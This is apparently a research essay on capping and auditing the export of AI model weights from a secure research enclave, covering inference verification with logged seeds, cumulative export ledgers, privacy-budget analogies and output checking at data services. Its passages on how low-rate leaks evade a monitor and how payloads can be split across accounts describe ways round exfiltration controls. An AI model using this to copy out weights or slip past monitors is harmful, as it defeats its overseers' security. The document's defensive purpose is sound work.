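Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1. One common method assigns "yes" the range from 0 to 0.6, "no" the range from 0.6 to 0.9, and "maybe" the rest. If the seed produces the random number 0.72, the program must pick "no". An output of "yes" would be wrong for that seed, even though a filter would not flag it.

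The check has five steps:

1. A trusted logger records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. The operator secretly picks some of these records at random.
3. A separate, trusted server reads each prompt with its recorded answer and calculates the probabilities at every position.
4. The server uses the seed to find the token that the program should have picked at each position, and compares it with the recorded one.
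5. Staff investigate if the differences exceed a set level.

In the third step, the server reads the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, because a single early difference would change all the text after it. Reading is also typically three to ten times faster than writing, since the server can process all positions at once.

The operator needs to check only a small part of the traffic. If an attacker has altered 1% of the answers, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer.

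### Why honest reruns differ

The server can't treat every mismatch as theft, because honest runs can differ due to the same rounding effects that disrupt compression with a shared model. The most common cause is batching. Servers process many requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

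*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three plausible choices. The amount of noise depends on the setting. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have. With a small Llama model on machines they controlled, the figure was 0.2%. An enclave's operator also controls its machines, so an enclave should start with less noise than a public service.

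The remaining noise limits how much information can pass the check. If the server would accept a(t) different tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

log₂ a(1) + log₂ a(2) + … bits

beyond what the prompt and seed already determine. A position with one acceptable token adds nothing, and a position with two adds one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token answer can carry 10 bits. At 2 bytes per token, the answer itself takes up 8,000 bits, so the usable share is about 0.13%.

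### How well the check works

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their estimate of a usable share below 0.5% comes from the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With so small a share, a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation assumes the attacker has every advantage, including an outside copy of the model's probabilities, so a real theft would probably be slower. But the leading closed models are far larger, and their noise could be different.

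The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts plot the rate in percent, so the abstract probably omits a percent sign. The rate applies to each token, so honest 500-token answers would average five false alarms each at 1%, but only one per twenty answers at 0.01%.

Even the lower rate adds up over many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026) reran honest answers from four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of the answers. They then built an alarm triggered by the first token that the 2025 rule classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of simulated honest streams of 250 answers and entirely missed one of the two simulated kinds of theft. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine results across tokens, so this tested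 one simple way to apply the rule.

Their own monitor gathers evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain and by less than 1 if it doesn't. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the monitor's largest step, those answers multiply the score by 5.5 and the others multiply it by 0.5. The average factor for honest traffic is then

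0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so honest traffic doesn't raise the expected score. The alarm goes off at 200, and a standard theorem limits the chance that an honest score ever gets there to 1 in 200. The 10% is itself an estimate, and allowing for error in it brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

The monitor raised no false alarms on the honest streams. It caught every simulated theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed and sent very little per token often went unnoticed for all 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed even the fastest of these leaks, at 0.03 bits per token. That rate is a usable share of about 0.2%, so the 200-fold slowdown would still hold.

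The limit on false alarms applies only while the prompts, model and equipment resemble those the operator used to set up the monitor. Researchers change their prompts with every experiment, so an enclave's operator would often have to set up the monitor again.

### What the operator has to trust

The 2025 scheme depends on several assumptions:

- The checking server runs the right code, even if an intruder controls the machines that produced the answers.
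- The log holds every message exactly as it left. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every cable that would fingerprint the traffic for this purpose.
- Nobody can predict or influence which records the server will check.
- The checking server doesn't become a new way out for the weights. It mainly has to report whether each answer passed, so its own cap can be very tight.
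- Nobody can choose or influence the seeds.
- Every outgoing message answers a recorded request, and the side channels described earlier are closed.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about who may choose the seeds. Their main threat model lets outside users choose them, but an appendix rules this out and warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if they do. An operator should follow the appendix and have a trusted machine draw the seeds.

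A research enclave does not need to keep secret which records it checks, because it can check all of them. It releases a few files a day, while a public service sends out millions of answers.

### Getting exact matches

If honest reruns matched perfectly, the server could reject any difference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit by fixing the processor type, software, number format, batch size and the way the processors divided the work. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the log needs one extra number for each step of the model.

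A service can also make its answers independent of the batch, though this slows it down somewhat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%, and that later work brought the loss down to about 34%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the added delay per token to between 4% and 17%. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a simpler method that keeps the batch size and layout fixed and uses standard software. That would suit an enclave with a few dozen users, where some wasted capacity matters less.

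Cryptographic proofs could replace reruns, but they are still slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running Llama 2 70B once and proving a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights.

### Reproducing a research export

Nobody has published a test of these methods on research files leaving an enclave. The case for using them there is inferred from a principle in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for policing agreements on AI computing: the better a permitted computation predicts an output, the less other information the output can carry. That should apply to a table of scores as much as to a chatbot's answer.

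A researcher would submit the analysis script and its settings along with the result. The operator would run the script on a separate machine, using clean copies of the model and data, and export the file that machine produced. The researcher's own file would stay inside the environment, along with anything an intruder had added to it.

| Export | How the operator could reproduce it | What a reviewer still has to check |
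|---|---|---|
| Scores and tables | Rerun the scoring script on the logged transcripts | The script |
| Agent transcripts | Rerun the model with the logged seeds, and the agent's commands in a saved copy of its workspace | The task and the files supplied to the agent |
| Activations | Run the model on the same texts | The choice of texts and layers |
| A probe or steering vector | Repeat the training with the same data and seed | The training data and the script |
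| Notes and written conclusions | Not possible | Everything |

Some evidence suggests that the middle rows are feasible. Cankaya's exact matches included some of the model's internal values as well as its token probabilities. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports bit-for-bit reruns of fine-tuning for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on matching equipment, and training a probe is a much smaller job.

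A successful rerun shows that a file came from the script, but the script could still be harmful. A script that copied weights into a results table would produce the same file when rerun, so someone has to read the code. Services that protect personal data already control the code researchers run. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes social media companies that often require approval of analysis code, restrict software libraries and review results before release. *ReLEAF* (2026), a framework for sharing sensitive data, requires researchers to submit self-contained functions that use only permitted libraries and return only what helps answer the research question.

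*ReLEAF* also requires researchers to round their numbers, which would help protect weights too. A score between 0 and 1 often takes up 64 bits in a file, but rounding it to three decimal places leaves 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. Researchers lose very little, because rounding changes a score by at most 0.0005, while on a test of 1,400 questions chance alone typically moves a score near 0.5 by about 0.013. Rounding also hides most of the small differences between reruns. For example, 0.71234 and 0.71236 both become 0.712.

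Fixed file formats leave even less room for hidden data. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard adapts a US government control that lists "adherence to protocol formats" as one way to prevent exfiltration. An enclave could limit exports to plain tables with fixed columns, row order and number of digits. A chart with 200 points might take up 100 kilobytes as an image, but its coordinates take up only about 500 bytes at three digits each. The operator could export the coordinates and have a program outside the enclave draw the chart.

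By default, the operator should refuse anything that should be reproducible but isn't, such as results from a run whose settings nobody recorded. This would sometimes block honest work, particularly early experiments run by hand, which the researcher would have to repeat with a script.

Written conclusions need a separate, much smaller allowance. One megabyte a day is enough for over 300 pages of plain text and is only 0.3% of a 0.34-gigabyte cap. If the operator could reproduce everything else exactly and reviewers caught every harmful script, a thief would need almost 700 years to take out 250 gigabytes at that rate. This safety margin doesn't justify raising the main cap, because an intruder might take over the machine that does the reruns.

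## Adding up exports across sessions, projects and people

Reviewers examine one file at a time, but a thief can spread the weights over many files, people and years. Suppose an enclave holds a model with 2 trillion parameters, and a thief wants a copy at 1 bit per parameter, or 250 gigabytes. The operator lets each project export 20 gigabytes, so one project can take out at most 8% of the model. A ledger of successive projects then looks like this:

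| Project | Exported | Total so far | Most of the model that could be outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 GB | 20 GB | 8% |
| 2nd | 20 GB | 40 GB | 16% |
| 6th | 20 GB | 120 GB | 48% |
| 12th | 20 GB | 240 GB | 96% |
| 13th | 20 GB | 260 GB | 100% |

The whole payload can be stolen without any project or session exceeding its limit. If each session may export 100 megabytes and twenty researchers each open two sessions a day, 4 gigabytes can leave daily, enough for the whole payload in about two months. A rate cap also fails if every project gets its own. At 0.34 gigabytes a day, the theft takes two years if all the projects share one cap, but 61 days if twelve projects each have that much.

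If twelve thieves each took a random 8% of the model, their pieces would overlap and together cover about 63% of it (1 − 0.92¹²). They could raise that to 96% just by agreeing on who takes which part.

The twelve teams could leak the weights without knowing it. An intruder who controls the enclave's servers could hide a piece of the weights in every team's files, and teams that publish their data would then pass the pieces to anyone who downloads it. The operator therefore has to set a single export budget for the model and count every account's exports against it, as if one person held all the accounts. In their 2025 paper on inference verification, Rinberg and colleagues recommend identity checks on privileged users. These checks help staff revoke a suspect's access quickly, but they don't make it safe to give each user a separate budget.

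The published proposals only partly cover adding up exports across sessions, projects and people. The limit in the Redwood Research post applies to everything a company's servers upload, so it is already a shared total. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues limits the rate and adds "bandwidth accounting" as a supporting measure, but does not set a lifetime total.

### What to charge to the ledger

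If one export can take 2^A different values and another can take 2^B, the two together can take

2^A × 2^B = 2^(A+B)

different values, so their bits add up. This remains true if the thief chooses the second export after studying the first. The next ledger follows three teams that share a budget of 50 gigabytes, a fifth of the payload.

| Event | Charge | Total so far | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
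| Team A exports 12 GB of transcripts, compressed to 3 GB | 3 GB | 3 GB | Only bits that cross the boundary can carry weights |
| Team B gets the same file from an archive outside the enclave | 0 | 3 GB | Nothing crosses the boundary |
| Team A corrects the transcripts and exports only the changes | 0.1 GB | 3.1 GB | The changes are new data |
| Team B exports charts made from the transcripts inside the enclave | 0.02 GB | 3.12 GB | The charts could contain hidden data |
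| Team A deletes its copy of the transcripts | 0 | 3.12 GB | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
| Team C carries out activations on an encrypted drive | 5 GB | 8.12 GB | A drive can carry weights too |

The outside archive saves budget whenever two teams need the same data. If the enclave sent the transcripts again, the operator would have to count another 3 gigabytes against the budget, because an intruder could have altered the second copy. Team B could also have made its charts without using any of the budget, by running its script on the archived file.

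An enclave that holds several models needs a ledger for each, and the operator should count every export against all of them, because a file could carry pieces of any model. The smallest budget then limits all exports from the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues' paper on text compression suggests stricter limits for more capable models, which would require keeping those models behind a separate boundary.

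A developer may also keep the same model in several places. Thiergart and colleagues allow multiple Weight Enclaves at different sites but forbid direct network connections between them. Each site would have to report its counter reading to a shared ledger, which takes only a few bytes a day.

### When a new version arrives

A developer that updates its model might want to reset the ledger to zero. That is safe if the new weights have nothing in common with the old ones, but if the two versions are similar, a thief can reuse any part of the old weights they already have.

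Let P be the payload of either version, E the amount exported before the update, and D the compressed size of the differences between the two versions. In the worst case, the thief already has a share E ÷ P of the old weights. To update that share, they need the same share of the differences, and they have to take the rest of the new model in full. If the differences are spread evenly, the new ledger should therefore open with a balance of

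E × (1 − D ÷ P)

or zero if D is larger than P.

Suppose 40 gigabytes have left and P is 250 gigabytes. After light fine-tuning, the differences might compress to 30 gigabytes, and the new ledger should then open at 35 gigabytes. After much heavier training, the differences might take up 500 gigabytes. The old pieces would then not help the thief, so the ledger could open at zero.

Usually only the developer can measure D. Some new models, such as Upstage's, take very few parameters from their predecessors. But a developer that lightly updates its model every two months and resets a 50-gigabyte budget each time would allow 300 gigabytes to leave in a year, more than the whole payload.

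The old version's ledger also has to stay open for as long as a copy remains in the enclave. Even if the developer regularly shuffles the weights, a thief may have saved an earlier copy. Brown and colleagues suggest also limiting transfers between machines inside the system, which would make saving such a copy harder. An operator who cannot rule out a saved copy should carry the full balance of past exports forward.

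### Measuring leaks in bits

Computer scientists had studied cumulative leaks long before anyone applied them to model weights. Quantitative information flow is a branch of security research that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's outputs. One of its main measures, min-entropy leakage, goes back to Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. It starts with the chance V that an observer guesses the whole secret in a single attempt:

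leakage in bits = log₂(V after the output ÷ V before it)

B exported bits can multiply the chance of guessing a random secret by at most 2^B, so they leak at most B bits. The export cap is based on this counting argument.

Shannon's mutual information, an older measure, averages over all possible outputs and can make a dangerous system look safe. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, argues that such measures do not give satisfactory security guarantees. Suppose a program reveals a 1,000-bit secret completely one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing. The average leak is about 100 bits, as if 90% of the secret were safe, but an observer has a 10% chance of learning all of it. The program's min-entropy leakage is about 997 bits.

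Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, study the total leakage when an observer sees several outputs that depend on the same secret. If each output's leakage is measured as its maximum over all the observer's possible starting beliefs, the total is at most the sum of the individual leakages, and it can be much lower. In one of their examples, an output leaks 0.848 bits of a one-bit secret, and a second output of the same kind leaks nothing more. Adding the two leakages gives 1.696 bits, more than the secret contains.

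However, adding up leakage can give too low a total if it is measured for an outsider with one particular set of beliefs. Suppose an outsider is 99% sure that a certain weight is positive and receives clues that are right nine times out of ten. One or two clues that the weight is negative don't change their best guess, so the measured leakage is zero in both cases, but three clues do change it. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore add a term to their bound when some values of the secret are more likely than others. An enclave's operator can avoid the problem by adding up file sizes, which limit the leakage whatever the outsider already believes.

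Their results also assume that one output doesn't influence another once the secret is fixed. A thief in an enclave can easily break that assumption by choosing each export based on earlier ones. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* uses a model without this assumption. The attacker can repeatedly request any information about a secret key, basing each request on previous answers, as long as the total number of bits stays under a lifetime limit. An export budget works the same way, with the weights in place of the key.

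### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to the statistics that an agency publishes. The amount of protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For any two databases that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results,

chance with one database ≤ e^ε × chance with the other

When ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. A simple way to achieve this for a count is to add noise that typically moves it by about 1 ÷ ε, which is 10 here. A larger ε means less noise and less privacy.

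Every published statistic uses up some of the privacy. Under basic composition, the values of ε add up, so 10,000 statistics at 0.01 each use a total of 100. Advanced composition gives a lower total in exchange for a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. For k statistics, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With the same 10,000 statistics and a δ of one in a million, the total is about 6.3. It is so much smaller because the noise makes some results point toward the truth about a person and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel out.

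The need for such a budget follows from a result that Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. They considered a database with one yes-or-no entry for each of n people, where a user can ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes".

Suppose the agency answers every possible question with an error of at most E. An attacker looks for any imaginary database that fits all the published answers to within E. For the group of people who have a "yes" in the real database and a "no" in the imaginary one, the real count is the group's full size and the imaginary count is zero. Both are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to people with the opposite mismatch, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 99% of the entries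 right.

That attack takes an impossible number of questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. If the errors are much smaller than √n, which is 100 in this example, a moderate number of random questions recovers nearly all the entries. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

### What carries over to weights

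| | Export budget | Quantitative information flow | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Bits that leave | How much better an outsider can guess a secret | How much one person's record can affect the results |
| Total for 10,000 equal releases | 10,000 times one release | At most 10,000 times one release, using worst-case leakage | 10,000 times by basic composition, about 630 times by advanced composition in the example above |
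| Protection for a short secret | None | Depends on which secret the analyst chooses to measure | Limits what anyone can learn from one person's record |

Export budgets and privacy budgets both have to cover all users together for as long as the secret matters. In both, further calculations on data that has already left use none of the budget, and nobody can restore the part that has been used.

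The lower total from advanced composition does not apply to weight exports, because it depends on noise and a thief who sends pieces of the weights adds none. Ten thousand exports of 1 megabyte each can carry 10 gigabytes of the model, and no accounting method reduces that total. Adding noise to research files would not help much, because an intruder who controlled the release machine could leave it out.

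The guarantee about content doesn't carry over either. The whole database of 10,000 yes-or-no entries would fit in 1,250 bytes, a negligible share of an export budget measured in gigabytes. An agency using differential privacy could publish a terabyte of heavily blurred tables while revealing very little about anyone, but those tables would use as much of an export budget as four copies of the model. A bit count can therefore show that most of the weights are still inside without showing that an export is harmless.

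### How the 2020 census divided its budget

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls this arguably the highest-stakes use of any formal privacy system, because census figures help determine political representation and how public money is allocated. The algorithm adds noise to counts at each geographic level, from the nation down to single blocks, and then adjusts the noisy counts to agree with one another.

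A policy committee within the Bureau controlled the total budget and how it was divided. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the committee aimed to meet accuracy targets for particular tables at particular geographic levels. A trial release in April 2021 used a total ε of 12.2. For the final redistricting data, the committee raised it to 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing units. About 35% of the budget for people went to the state level, 31% to groups of blocks, and 4% to single blocks.

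*Census TopDown* (2022) compares this process to a fiscal budget that officials allocate until they have spent it all. The final total, an ε of 17.14, made the formal guarantee weak because it allows one person's record to change the chance of a result by a factor of up to about 28 million. The real protection may have been much better than this worst case, but the figure shows how far a committee may raise a budget to make the data useful.

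Many users still thought the data were too noisy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges concerns that the noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from the Bureau's statistical products. The Bureau now has to publish less detail, for example by rounding numbers or combining groups, or withhold figures as a last resort. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) complained that the order postponed most decisions about how to carry it out.

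Complaints continued after the ban. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines argues that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), written for users of public data, reports that even critics of the 2020 method worry about losing local information. It also reports that one-year results from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, are delayed indefinitely.

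Accounts of a conference session in August 2026 differ on how much data the public will lose. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relies on attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed they would pull entire data sets. The Bureau says the permitted methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. An official at the session said disclosure avoidance had historically hurt those same groups the most.

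An enclave's operator is in much the same position as the Bureau after the ban, since the only way to use less of an export budget is to send less data. Dividing the budget is harder for the operator, who has to reserve some of it for projects that nobody has proposed yet, whereas the Bureau knew in advance which tables it had to publish.

### Ways to share out an export budget

Equal shares are simple but don't suit projects with very different needs. If 25 projects share 50 gigabytes, each gets 2 gigabytes. An evaluation team that exports its scores and a sample of transcripts might use 20 megabytes, or 1% of its share. An interpretability team that needs a 4.9-gigabyte sample of activations could not export it. Equal shares also reward researchers for splitting one project into several, so the operator has to check who is behind each application.

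The operator can reserve part of the export budget for urgent safety investigations and later attempts to reproduce a result. Without a reserve, early projects could use up the budget before anyone knew which findings most needed checking. Under a shared cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day, teams could use up a 50-gigabyte budget in 147 days. To make it last two years, the operator would have to limit releases to an average of 68 megabytes a day.

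The operator could also approve small requests automatically and review large ones. A team asking for several gigabytes would have to explain why it can't do the analysis inside the environment and why a smaller sample wouldn't be enough, and say whether other teams could use the same file. The threshold for review should apply to a project's total exports, because otherwise a team could avoid review by splitting a large file into small requests.

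Charging for each gigabyte exported would encourage researchers to compress their files and leave out data they don't need. But if the operator charged money, a company could outbid a university or a small nonprofit to export data of less public value. The operator could avoid this by giving each project a fixed number of credits, and could require more credits per gigabyte as the export budget ran down. It would still have to decide how many credits each project deserves, so the problem of dividing the budget would remain.

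A mixture of automatic allowances and reviewed requests seems most practical. From a budget of 50 gigabytes, the operator could give 100 projects an automatic allowance of 100 megabytes each, set aside 30 gigabytes for reviewed requests and keep 10 gigabytes in reserve. Like the census committee, the reviewers should start by asking what the data are for. Limits on each project are still useful because they stop one careless or malicious team from using up the shared budget.

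### When the budget runs out

Researchers can keep working inside the environment after the export budget is used up, but they can't export new data. This would affect fields with large exports much more than others. A 50-gigabyte budget would run out during the third project if each project exported 20 gigabytes, but it would last for 2,500 projects if each exported 20 megabytes.

The operator should set aside the separate allowance for written findings at the start, so that a warning about a dangerous model can always get out. One megabyte a day adds up to only 0.73 gigabytes over two years. Outside researchers could inspect larger files at the enclave, although this requires time, travel and the operator's permission.

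Another option is to raise the budget, but going from 50 to 75 gigabytes increases the largest share of the model that could have leaked from 20% to 30%. The people responsible for the model's security should have to approve that increase explicitly, because a series of small exceptions could add up to the whole model.

A developer could also withhold embarrassing evidence by saying the export budget is used up, or allow extra exports for a study that makes its model look good. An independent auditor should therefore be able to read the ledger and the reasons for each refusal. The auditor could also check whether the budget is still necessary, since a model may no longer need one once anyone can download a more capable model.

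## What secure research data services teach about reviewing exports

A budget limits how much data leaves, but the operator also needs people who can look at a file and decide whether to release it. Services that hold confidential records have employed such people for about twenty years. Researchers analyse tax, health or business records inside a closed computing environment, and staff check the results before releasing them, a step the services call output checking. Only some of their methods transfer to an enclave, because the services protect facts about people, which can be very small, while the enclave protects weights, which are very large.

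The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) opened its Secure Research Service in 2004. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers, with about 1,900 active at any time on about 800 projects. OpenSAFELY, a service for research on patients' health records, comes from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford. Researchers who use it write programs that run on the records and produce tables and charts, but they don't see the records directly.

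In the United States, the Census Bureau and partner institutions run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) makes researchers responsible for knowing the rules. Researchers must also pass a background investigation, which makes them unpaid employees of the Bureau (Georgetown FSRDC slides, 2019).

### The Five Safes

Many of these services organise their precautions under five headings, called the Five Safes. The table follows the description in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) and adds each heading's closest equivalent in an enclave.

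| Heading | In a data service | In an enclave for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Staff approve the purpose of the research | The operator approves a research plan |
| Safe people | Researchers complete training and get authorisation | The operator vets and trains visitors |
| Safe data | Staff remove names and supply only the data the project needs | No close equivalent |
| Safe settings | The facility blocks unapproved ways of moving data in or out | An isolated network and an egress cap |
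| Safe outputs | Staff check results before release | Staff check exports before release |

The third row is the weak point. A data service can remove names and addresses before a researcher arrives, so a later mistake reveals less. A developer can't remove detail from the weights without changing the model the researcher came to study. It can give some researchers a program that reads activations but not weights, but those who fine-tune the model need more access.

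### Checking one table

Suppose a researcher wants to publish how much companies in one county spend on research. The published table would contain the first three columns below, but the checker also needs the other three.

| Industry | Companies | Total spending | Largest company | Second largest | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 42 | £60m | £9m | £7m | £44m |
| Aircraft | 15 | £200m | £185m | £10m | £5m |
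| Software | 6 | £12m | £4m | £3m | £5m |

The checker first counts the companies in each row. A common minimum is 10, and the software row has fewer, so it fails. With so few companies, someone who knew what several of them spent could estimate what the others spent.

The aircraft row has enough companies, but one accounts for nearly all the spending. The second-largest company could subtract its own £10 million from the total and conclude that its rival spent at most £190 million, which is within 3% of the true figure. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) describes two tests for this kind of dominance. The first requires the companies outside the top two to spend, together, at least a set percentage of what the largest spends. At 10%, those companies would need to spend £18.5 million, but they spend only £5 million. The second test limits the top few companies'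 share of the total. The top two account for 97.5% here, which exceeds a typical limit of 90%.

The researcher could merge the two failed rows. The merged row would cover 21 companies that spend £212 million in total, but the companies outside the top two still spend only £17 million, so it would fail as well. A single row for all three industries would pass both tests but show very little about any of them.

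The food row passes, but the checker still has to compare it with earlier releases, because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a company's figures when combined. Statisticians call this differencing. Suppose a previous paper reported that the 41 food companies more than a year old spent £57 million. Anyone who knows which company is new can subtract one total from the other and learn that it spent £3 million.

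Green and colleagues describe differencing as unsolvable in theory, because a checker would have to consider every past and future release. Even checking only past releases quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 earlier tables, a checker would have to compare a new table with each one, as well as with about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Services therefore limit the search, for example to recent results by the same researcher.

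An enclave's export ledger avoids this problem, because file sizes simply add up.

### Fixed rules and judgment

In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie compare two ways of applying such tests. Under fixed rules, the service never releases a table with fewer than the minimum number of people in any cell. It then has to choose between a low minimum, which protects people less, and a high one, which blocks harmless results.

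Under principles-based checking, a researcher can ask for an exception to the minimum if the result reveals nothing confidential, the detail matters to the research and such requests are rare. A checker can also refuse a table that meets the minimum. Because exceptions are possible, the service can set a stricter minimum, often 10 instead of 3.

Rules that cover every case are hard to write. Alves and Ritchie mention a 17-word rule about minimum counts that grew to 47 words as its author tried to cover special cases, and it then took a specialist to interpret. Researchers can also follow a rule and still reveal what it was meant to hide. Green and colleagues give the example of a ban on reporting that 0% of a group went to college. A researcher could instead write that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% had only school qualifications, which add up to 100% and so show that nobody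 went to college.

Fixed rules work well when a computer applies them to a narrow range of results. Statistics Norway runs a service that initially required at least 1,000 observations for a table and made every decision automatically. Users liked getting an answer at once. LISSY, a service for research on income and wealth, handled 73,000 requests in 2018 with a small staff. Its computers apply simple rules and can send doubtful cases to a person.

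Alves and Ritchie prefer the principles-based approach and estimate from their own experience that 80% to 90% of outputs are routine enough to be checked automatically or by staff with little training. They acknowledge that the costs of different systems are hard to compare. Ritchie developed much of the theory behind the approach, so an independent comparison would be useful.

An enclave probably needs fixed rules for an export's size and file format, and judgment for its purpose and content. Exceptions depend on a checker believing the researcher's reason, and a thief can invent a plausible one. A checker should refuse the reason given in Preen and colleagues' demonstration of an exception request, "Trust me, I'm a professor!", but might accept a better one. If approved exceptions still count against the cap, a checker who believes a false reason lets out one file rather than the whole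 model.

### Staff, delays and refusals

In the American centers, researchers cannot take out even their notes or programs without review. The researcher prepares a request, an administrator at the center reviews it, and a disclosure avoidance officer then approves it or refers it to a review board (FSRDC, 2024). Clearance can take three weeks or longer, according to UIC's *Chicago Research Data Center*.

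Two people at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) independently check every output, according to *SOAR*, from DARE UK, a British programme to improve secure research facilities. High demand has slowed this work, and the ONS's *Service updates* includes an apology for longer waits. In June 2024, the ONS replaced its several levels of clearance with one to speed up the process, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

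OpenSAFELY has published the most detailed figures. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Files in a typical request (median) | 5 |
| Requests answered within 2 days | 49% |
| Requests answered within 7 days | 91% |
| Reviews that took under 10 minutes | about 55% |
| Reviews that took under 30 minutes | about 95% |

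The last two rows come from 75 requests that reviewers timed. The waiting times end when the checkers reply. That reply may ask for changes, so a researcher could wait longer for the final release.

By late 2022, OpenSAFELY was receiving more than 40 requests a month. If two checkers each spent half an hour on every request, 40 requests would take 40 hours, or about a week's work for one person. An enclave with a few dozen researchers could handle that workload, as long as its researchers exported similarly small files.

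Refusals and errors are much harder to measure. The Bennett Institute (2025) reports that many outputs never leave OpenSAFELY, but some may have stayed there because nobody needed to publish them. Its figures for 2021 and 2022 include neither a refusal rate nor the number of unsafe results that checkers missed. Without an error rate, an enclave's operator can't assume that human reviewers catch, say, 95% of bad exports, and so can't reduce the usable share to match.

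Some services check much less. Green and colleagues found in 2020 that Belgium, Sweden and the European Central Bank relied on researchers to follow the guidance, while Denmark checked only a random selection of results from experienced researchers. Trusting experienced users may work for statistics, where most problems are accidental, but it would be a poor rule for an enclave because a patient thief could export harmless files until the operator stopped checking.

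### What ACRO and SACRO changed

ACRO is a free program that checks results as researchers produce them. A researcher adds "acro" to the front of the usual command for making a table. The program then makes the table, counts the contributors to each cell, runs the dominance tests and shows which cells failed. In a demonstration with data on grants, it blanked out 7 of 24 cells, six because they had too few contributors and one because a few contributors accounted for too much of the total.

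The researcher can fix the table immediately instead of waiting days for a refusal. SACRO, the wider project, adds a viewer that shows checkers the results, any failed tests and the researcher's explanations. A "pass" means the output met minimum standards that staff would otherwise have checked by hand. Preen and colleagues stress that it doesn't certify the output as safe.

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a trial of a checking program at Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish facility. Staff ran the program on files from past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. This is encouraging, but the account doesn't give the number of files or errors, and Grampian was a partner in the project. The program also can't check for differencing, a problem that has "no current satisfactory solution" according to the report.

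Installing the tools can also be a problem. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that in a later trial at the ONS, the Python version worked, but the versions for Stata and R, two other programs that statisticians use, had compatibility problems.

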